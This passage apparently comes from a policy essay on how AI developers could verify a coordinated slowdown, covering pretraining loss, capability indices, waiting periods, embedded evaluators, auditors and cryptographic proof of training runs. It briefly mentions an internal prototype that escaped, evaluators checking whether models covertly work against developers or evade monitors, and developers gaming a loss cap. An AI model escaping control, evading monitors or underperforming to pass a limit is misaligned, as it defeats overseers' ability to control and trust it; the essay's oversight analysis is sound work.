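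METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate and a little over five months at the later one.

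The second line covers less than a year, and the break has more than one possible cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so that two years of ordinary human research reached its models at once. If so, this was a burst of progress, and there is no reason to expect the new rate to last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement, partly because newer models train on more code and OpenAI tested them on code. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and the company may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4.

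The tokenizer affects the loss because the loss is an average per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 200 for each. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 200 longer ones, their losses are 0.80 and 1.00. The difference between these equally good models is nearly as large as the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem if both developers use the same text.

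Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, 12 days after OpenAI, in a reply by its chief science officer, who wrote that he was "responding in kind" (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This was a small case of mutual disclosure, although neither company had promised it and nobody outside had checked the curves. The companies used different data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Anthropic also said it had talked with OpenAI about pacing, according to 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026).

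### Where OpenAI and Anthropic disagree

Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Loss suits this purpose because developers can measure it during training, before the model has learned to act as an agent and before anyone uses it. Loss also keeps changing after models reach the top scores on older tests.

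Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, and he supports sharing it. His main objection is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A ban on losses below 0.88 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

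OpenAI's curve also barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which the company introduced its reasoning models. A rival that saw only the curve could have concluded that OpenAI had nearly stopped.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a loss limit. He used 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their ECI scores to the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The result was much the same whether he measured loss on code or on web pages, which weakens Ord's worry about code, at least for open models.

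Ivanov concluded that if the result carries over to the frontier companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because developers would put more effort into training that the cap does not cover. Kaplan fears this shift because heavier reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models could be less safe. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

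A cap also gives developers an incentive to make their results look worse instead of better. Ivanov points out that a model built never to produce the letter Z would have an infinite loss and could still be extremely capable. Less extreme versions of this trick might get a model past the cap, so an assessor would have to test the model that the developer actually uses for further training.

Kaplan proposes three measures in place of a single cap on loss: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the figures for models that outsiders cannot use. Pachocki's limits already allowed for other measurements, so the two companies are closer than headlines about a rejected speed limit suggest. They still differ on what should trigger a halt.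 Anthropic's capability score comes later than loss, so more of the training is complete before anyone knows that a model has passed the threshold. But a developer that relied on loss alone could pass the threshold without knowing it. Developers therefore need both figures, with loss as an early warning and the capability score as the test of whether a model has passed the threshold.

### Tests of finished models

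Capability scores become sensitive to small choices in the arithmetic as the best models approach full marks on a test. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found this in the index that Kaplan wants to use. Scores also depend on how much text a model may write while working on a problem. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output. That might explain why OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend in 2026 while the ECI and METR's own index do not. This is only a hypothesis, but developers reporting scores would have to agree on how much output to allow.

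Changes in how fast a score rises are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had sped up since 2023, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, broke the index down by company. OpenAI's rate roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Both changes could have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, rather than from AI-run research. A score's rise can also slow because a method has run out of easy gains, so a flat score is weak evidence of restraint unless the developer's compute and staff effort changed at about the same time.

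METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, to measure AI models' capability in hours of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours for public models, with the later figure measured on newer and harder tasks.

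The time horizons in hours are much less certain than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, an error of that size equals more than four months of progress, so an agreement with a limit of, for example, 40 hours could take effect several months early or late. A limit on the doubling time would be less sensitive to this error, but measuring the doubling time takes several models and many months.

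METR's figures cover public models, but a slowdown also has to cover internal ones. The OpenAI prototype that escaped in July, discussed earlier, shows how far internal models can diverge from public ones. METR has also graphed the capability scores of Anthropic's internal models, but it was not allowed to share most of the underlying data (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). Other companies could therefore see the graph but not recalculate the scores.

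### AI's share of research

If AI systems increasingly build their successors, research could speed up before any test score rises. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. It gives Anthropic's current figures and says the company would expect them to shift if companies coordinated on pacing.

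The share of research done by AI is hard to define. Anthropic's earlier figure, that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code, leaves out choosing which experiments to run. A model can also write a lot of code that adds little.

Even a well-defined share becomes harder to use as it grows. Suppose AI does a fraction *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, which is 5 times at 80%, 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%. Overstating the share by five percentage points hardly changes the estimated speed when the true share is 20%, but doubles it at 90%. The real gains would be smaller because AI takes time and people have to check its work. Comparing how long similar projects took before and after a new model arrived would be more informative, but collecting the data would take months.

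### A waiting period for new models

A waiting period limits AI's role in research without requiring anyone to measure that role exactly. In November, Amodei proposed a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement as one of five principles for legislation. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

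The effect of a wait depends on how much better the new model is than the previous one. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by

*w*(1 − 1/*r*) days.

If a new model speeds up research by a quarter (*r* = 1.25), a 60-day wait delays research by 12 days and a 14-day wait by less than three. If the new model doubles the speed, the delays are 30 days and seven. The rule delays research little while models improve gradually and more when they improve in large steps, which is when a delay is most useful. The wait also applies to each new model, so the delays add up. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, more than twice the length of a single wait, though they regarded even that as small.

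To show that it had kept to the waiting period, a developer would first have to fix the starting date. Training produces many intermediate versions of a model, and a company could begin using one of them before declaring the model finished. dprkay's reading of METR's graph suggests that the company would lose little capability by doing so. Two of Anthropic's internal models appear to be different versions of models it released, and the gaps in score are equal to only about three weeks of progress. The waiting period should therefore cover every version above an agreed capability score and run from the date of the last substantial training.

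The developer could record a digital fingerprint of the finished parameter file on that date. Logs from the servers that run the model would then show which teams used it and for what. Safety researchers need access during the wait, so someone would have to check that work labelled as safety testing was not ordinary research. The records should also show whether the new model wrote training data for another model, since a company could pass on the new model's abilities that way even if no researcher used it. A sudden increase in experiments or merged code during the wait would be a reason to investigate further.

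### Figures that cover one another's gaps

A workable declaration could contain five figures:

1. Compute on all owned and rented chips each month, divided among pretraining, later training, research, internal use of models and paying customers.
2. The total compute and the dates of every training run above 10^25 FLOP, with all stages counted together.
3. The change in pretraining loss from one model to the next, measured per character on a fixed text that the developer has never seen.
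4. Capability scores and time horizons for the best internal model, with an agreed limit on output.
5. The date of each new model's first use in research, with the server records that support it.

If a developer kept its compute constant but found better pretraining methods, the first two figures would suggest restraint, but the third would show the improvement. If it turned to reinforcement learning instead, loss would stay flat, but later training would take a larger share of compute and capability scores would rise. If it held back its finished models and used them to speed up its research, the fifth figure would show this, and the compute used by its own staff and agents probably would too. Developers could report AI's share of research alongside the five figures as context, but companies could too easily define it differently for it to serve as a limit.

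The third figure is the easiest to start with, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already published something similar. At first, a rival could check whether each company's own curve had become less steep, without comparing the two companies' levels. The second and third figures together would reveal how efficient a developer's methods are, so companies may refuse to give both to the same competitor.

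None of the five figures would reflect an improvement that a developer had discovered in small experiments but not yet used. The research share of compute would show that experiments continued, but not what they found. If gw is right about OpenAI, two years of accumulated research produced a sevenfold change in slope when the company applied it to a large model. If a coordinated slowdown limited only training, research could accumulate in the same way and cause a similar jump when the slowdown ended.

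## Choosing who receives the information

A company that refuses to tell a competitor both its training compute and its pretraining loss may still show them to a third party that reports only whether the company has stayed within the agreed limits. The possible recipients differ in how much they could see, how independent they are, and whether rivals would believe them.

| Recipient | Access | Independence | Technical skill | Risk of leaks | Would rivals believe it? |
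|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Little, because companies would hold back | None, since they compete | Very high | Highest, since they can use what they learn | Yes, if they can check the figures |
| Shared auditor | The same material from every company | Depends on who pays and who can end the contract | High, but with few staff | One break-in could expose several companies | Probably, since it inspects them too |
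| Evaluators inside each company | The most, including internal models and staff | Weak if the company can remove them | High | Moderate, since records can stay on site | Depends on what they may publish |
| Industry standards body | Mostly tests of models near release | Weak if its members control it | High if members lend staff | Moderate | Probably, if all the leaders belong |
| National government | Whatever the law compels | Independent of companies, but not of national interests | Uneven | Moderate | At home more than abroad |
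| The public | Only what companies release | Complete | High in places | Total | Only as far as outsiders can check |

Direct exchange between rivals has some support inside the industry. In September 2026, Elon Musk called for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies to test one another's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a survey in which 51 experts rated the idea of AI companies scrutinising each other's work at 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, among the lowest scores of the proposals. Respondents from the companies gave it 1.2 and academics 0.3, though the difference was not statistically significant. But testing a rival's nearly finished model shows little about how fast the rival is progressing, and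 the training records that would show this are the ones companies most want to keep from competitors.

### A pause triggered by one company's discovery

Alaga and Schuett's own proposal needs much less disclosure. Under coordinated pausing, a dangerous discovery at one developer stops related work at all of them. The scheme has five steps:

1. **Evaluate.** The developer or an outside tester checks each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.
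2. **Pause.** If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already released, and publishes no related research.
3. **Notify.** The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. **Investigate.** The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
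5. **Resume.** Work restarts when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

The four versions differ mainly in who runs these steps.

| Version | Who tests | How rivals find out | Who checks the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Published results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
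| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer tells them | The other developers, backed by contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett liked voluntary pausing least, although it is the easiest to start. They doubted that companies would sign a binding agreement with one another, and noted that a company that signed could still break it and pay the penalty. They preferred the mutual auditor for the near term, followed eventually by a legal duty. They also thought using a third party might avoid some of the antitrust problems.

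In the mutual-auditor version, each developer's contract allows the auditor to tell the other developers when a model fails. The auditor gives every developer's models the same tests, so no company can choose easier ones. But the auditor's judgement could cost a company billions of dollars in revenue, and companies may not accept that unless their main competitors do too. If each company hired its own auditor instead, the thresholds might differ, and a company that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. A leader could dishonestly trigger one to hold its competitors back.

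The notice in step three reveals very little, perhaps only that a model has failed and on what kind of test, though rivals do learn from it that the capability is within reach. For a slowdown, a bigger limitation is that the notice is sent only when a model fails. A company whose models keep passing can go as fast as it likes, and its rivals hear nothing. Developers could fix this by having the auditor also send a notice for other reasons, such as a training run above an agreed size. The auditor would have to monitor research as well, since Alaga and Schuett too feared a jump in capability after a pause.

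Alaga and Schuett conceded that they had no empirical evidence for their scheme's benefits. The pause that Altman described after the Hugging Face break-in was close to a natural trial of the first half of the scheme, but no agreement required OpenAI's rivals to pause as well.

### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators inside the company in September, he called them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Most violations of a slowdown agreement would also happen before release.

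In October Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto the conclusions they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because compute and training information is commercially sensitive. Evaluators, rather than the public, see this information and share their evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

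OpenAI followed on 16 November with a more restricted pilot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- Apollo Research has a team of six working inside the company for four months, to look for signs that models work covertly against their developers.
- METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour.
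- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

In September, Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part and decides on any request for further access. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and it expected to deepen the relationships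 over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's promise.

Limits on what evaluators can publish matter as much for a slowdown as limits on what they can see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement with OpenAI under which Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The paper treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the arrangement.

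Transluce is not allowed to publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This arrangement might be tolerable in a study of testing methods, but it would make a slowdown agreement almost useless, because a company that broke its promise would most likely do so with an internal model.

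Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors does not solve this problem either. Karpf objects that governments impose supervisors on banks, which is a point about the supervisors' power. But American bank supervisors report to their agency, and the law keeps most of their findings confidential, so a competing bank learns very little from them. Even if AI companies copied this arrangement exactly, with full government backing, their rivals would have no evidence of a slowdown unless the agency agreed to tell them.

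### What METR could reveal about Anthropic's pace

METR has already assessed how fast a frontier company is progressing, and did most of that work before its new access at Anthropic began. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave METR internal training metrics, interviews with researchers and scores for unreleased models between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR also learned when models had become available to most employees, which is close to what a slowdown declaration would need, the date a model was first used in research. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

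Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI by October, though that was a subjective estimate.

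The assessment also corrected the impression left by Anthropic's public statement. In August the company had told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. A confidential version of that report put the central estimate of the speedup just below two, with the caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A rival that saw only the public statement would have received an accurate but rather misleading declaration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

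METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions and explain where redactions mattered, but rivals could not check the assessment in detail.

That may be enough for a competitor deciding whether to keep its own promise, if the slowdown is large. Suppose Anthropic halved its pace and METR's uncertainty shrank in proportion. The plausible range would move from 1.3–3 to 0.65–1.5, and METR could probably see the difference. If Anthropic cut its pace by only a quarter, the new range would be about 1–2.25, most of which would overlap with the old one. METR might do better, because some errors would affect both measurements equally and cancel out. Even so, an agreement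 that relied on this kind of assessment would need either a large reduction or evidence, such as chip records, that shows a small one more clearly.

METR has come closest to acting as a shared auditor. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about trends in their pace of progress. None of them had the right to approve the final report. But a company could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not disclose that it had done so. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A joint slowdown would require an auditor to disclose withdrawals and compare companies, because each participant needs to know whether the others are still taking part and keeping to the same limits.

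Collecting secrets from several companies also makes an auditor a more attractive target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems in the other. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. Alaga and Schuett thought auditors were unlikely to have the defences of a leading AI company and suggested isolated rooms for the most sensitive work. OpenAI's assessors work on site, and OpenAI provides Transluce's devices. This reduces the risk of leaks but also gives OpenAI more control over the evaluators' work.

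### Hassabis's standards body and the White House Accord

An industry standards body could apply one set of tests to every company. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. By mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht's summary of CNN's reporting.

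Such a body would know about upcoming releases and could compare models from different companies fairly. It would judge the pace of development poorly unless it also tested internal models, since a company could use a strong model for research long before submitting it. Its authority would depend on membership. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A voluntary AI body would have neither advantage, though it could follow the example of INPO, the American nuclear industry's safety body.

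On 29 September President Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
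2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The reports therefore go only to each company's own board, and the accord does not require companies to show them to the government or to competitors. The auditors check whether controls work, and a company could pass that check while speeding up its development of new models. The signatories' agreement to meet regularly to set standards and best practices is more promising for mutual disclosure. They could use those meetings to agree on common definitions of the figures needed for a slowdown, within the limits of competition law.

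The accord adds no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei considered it only "a start", while David Sacks, who now advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would go further by requiring frontier companies to embed outside evaluators.

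### What companies already report

A rival can learn more about pace from the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026, without being legally required to, than from any existing reporting channel. Some governments can see more, but they keep most of what they receive to themselves.

| Channel | Status in December 2026 | Main recipient | What reaches rivals | What it shows about pace |
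|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August | European Commission | A list of covered models, which the Commission must publish | When a model passes 10^25 FLOP |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | The Commission's AI Office | Some summaries of safety documents | A little, in confidential reports |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | The public and a state emergency office | Safety policies and reports on new models | Almost nothing |
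| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | The public and a state financial regulator | Safety policies | Almost nothing |
| US testing agreements | Voluntary | The federal testing centre, CAISI | Nothing routinely | Capabilities shortly before release |
| August framework | Voluntary, with no plan to publish the text | US officials | Nothing routinely | Capabilities shortly before release |
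| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary | Member companies | Threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities | Occasional hints |
| Paris Call | Signed in November, with no deadlines | Other signatories | Alerts about serious incidents | Nothing directly |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to declare training runs. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. A frontier run can pass that total within days, so the notice could arrive near the start of the run. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including the compute used and the length of training, and the Commission can demand to see it. But these duties apply to models for the European market, and may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. Companies that sign the code of practice, which describes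 how to meet the Act's requirements, also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards.

California's law is narrower but explicitly covers internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models. They must also publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The summaries cover risk, but not how much the models speed up research. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said could miss capable models. New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to resemble California's law, but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

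Federal arrangements rely on companies' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI before release. It has also renegotiated earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

In August the White House added a voluntary framework under which companies can submit a model for up to 30 days of government review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and that it appeared to leave out models whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the company's employees would have limited access to the model. This restriction resembles the waiting period discussed earlier, and the government's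 access logs could show whether the company had complied. But officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, and by then a company might have been using them in research for months.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the only channel that already carries regular safety information between rivals. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Alaga and Schuett had suggested requiring members to commit to pausing, with the Forum passing on notices of failed tests. The Forum could carry such notices through its existing channel, but the 2025 agreement does not include a commitment to pause.

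The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 includes shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China had not. An incident alert can reveal to a rival that a powerful internal model exists, as OpenAI's did in July, but a company that avoids accidents can speed up without sending an alert.

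### Whether the industry should police itself

Most of these channels rely on companies choosing to take part, and companies also choose which evaluators inspect them. Karpf thinks this will fail even if Amodei is sincere, because evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff with the same skills but a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. If the industry's funders matched the salaries, the evaluators would depend on people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse.

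Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has also acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff and that it shares a research centre with some of those staff. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

Evaluators can partly rebut the charge that they depend on the companies they study. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should help with staffing. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. METR also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic, over the early-warning threshold, which is better evidence of independence.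 But METR receives model access and usage credits from the companies it studies, and it admitted in its four-company report that the need for good working relationships had affected how hard it resisted redactions.

Defenders of voluntary checks can also point out that the alternative in 2026 was often no check at all. Trump wanted the companies to police themselves, and his administration's review framework was secret. Karpf noted that Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. That would improve accountability, but it would not give developers monthly reports on their rivals' training runs. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing is critical but cannot change companies' behaviour by itself. She wanted measurement standards, a way to report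 failures to outsiders and a duty to correct them.

Karpf's objection applies more strongly to setting the limits of a slowdown than to enforcing them. Companies that fear a rival is secretly racing ahead have good reason to want strict checks on each other. They have much less reason to choose a strict limit, since they all profit from a loose one. Companies could therefore be reasonable enforcers of limits set by a government, but an agreement they wrote and enforced themselves would deserve Karpf's suspicion.

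Evaluators would need firmer terms for this role. The host company should not be able to redact the finding of whether it kept within the limits, even if it could redact the evidence. It also should not be able to leave silently, as companies could in METR's pilot. If it restricted its evaluators or sent them away, the other participants should be told the same day, because they might get no other warning of a breakout.

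## Proving declared work without giving away secrets

To confirm a company's figures, an evaluator has to look at records the company hides from its rivals. The model weights are the easiest secret to exploit, because a thief gets the finished model without paying for its training. Training methods may be worth more in the long run, because a rival can use them to get more out of its chips on every later model. A rival can also use data sources to decide what to buy or collect, and product plans to decide when to launch. The location and defences of data centres interest spies and saboteurs more than competitors.

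The figures that a slowdown needs are less sensitive than these records. From least to most revealing, they are roughly:

1. the total number of chips
2. the date a new model enters research use
3. the compute and dates of each large training run
4. the monthly division of compute
5. capability scores for internal models
6. pretraining loss, especially next to compute.

A developer might show all six items to an auditor, but proving them is harder because the most direct proof of a run's compute is its code, data and intermediate weights. Developers therefore need ways to support a figure without handing over those records.

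### Coarser figures and secure rooms

The easiest way to protect secrets is to report less precisely. A developer can give a range instead of an exact total, combine several runs, or wait before publishing. Any company could do this today, but it doesn't prove that the reports are true, and it can hide the behaviour that the agreement is meant to reveal. If five companies of equal size publish only their combined training compute, and one of them doubles its own, the total rises by 20% and nobody can tell from it which company is responsible. A quarterly figure published three months late describes work that is up to six months old, which in Gan's model is long enough for a follower that broke out late in a pause to catch up. Auditors therefore need current figures, though late ones may be good enough for the public.

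A secure room lets an inspector work with exact records without taking them away. The computers inside have no outside connection, and only an agreed result leaves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a version for rival governments, a "trusted cluster" of chips whose security satisfies both sides. The developer loads its real data, code and weights onto the cluster, agreed programs check them, and the other side learns whether they passed.

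Such a room can be used to check almost any claim, but both sides have to trust the building and everything in it. Evaluators already read confidential records on company premises, but no one has built a computing facility that two hostile governments trust. Scher and Thiergart called that "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They also thought that physical access could often substitute for technology that isn't ready, and most other proposals rely on such access too. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, seven use on-site inspectors, four use cryptographic proofs of training and three use re-runs of declared work.

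### Sealing a record

A cryptographic commitment fixes a record before anyone checks it. The developer runs the record through a hash function and gives the auditor the resulting short fingerprint. The auditor cannot work back from the fingerprint to the record. If the developer later produces a record that differs by even one character, its fingerprint will not match. For a short record, such as a monthly total, the developer first adds a long random number, since a rival could otherwise compute the fingerprint of every plausible total until one matched. The developer can also combine the fingerprints of many pages into one, and later reveal a single page without showing the rest.

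Commitments take little computation and work at any scale, although the developer has to store the originals. They prove only that a record has not changed since the developer sealed it. A developer can seal a false record, so the auditor also needs evidence linking the record to what the machines ran.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for one such link. Devices on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would fingerprint everything that enters or leaves. The auditor would receive only the fingerprints and could later demand the originals for inspection in a secure facility. Optical splitters would let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. The designers expect it to work for clusters of more than 100,000 chips but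 have not built the device.

### Replaying part of a training run

Much of the later work on checking training runs builds on Shavit's proposal. While a model trains, software built into the chips pauses them at random moments and fingerprints the weights in their memory. The developer keeps a "training transcript" containing the settings, the data in order, and regular copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Once the developer has sealed the transcript, the auditor picks some segments at random. A computer in the trusted cluster repeats the training for each segment from its starting checkpoint and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

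Suppose a developer logs a run in 1,000 segments and an auditor replays 20. If the developer falsified a fraction *f* of the segments, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^20.

An auditor who replays twenty segments has an 88% chance of catching a developer that falsified 10% of them, and an 18% chance if it falsified 1%. In the game described earlier, twenty replays would deter the larger fraud even with the prize of 30, but would not deter the smaller one even with the prize of 12. To have a 90% chance of catching the smaller fraud, the auditor would have to replay about 205 segments, a fifth of the run.

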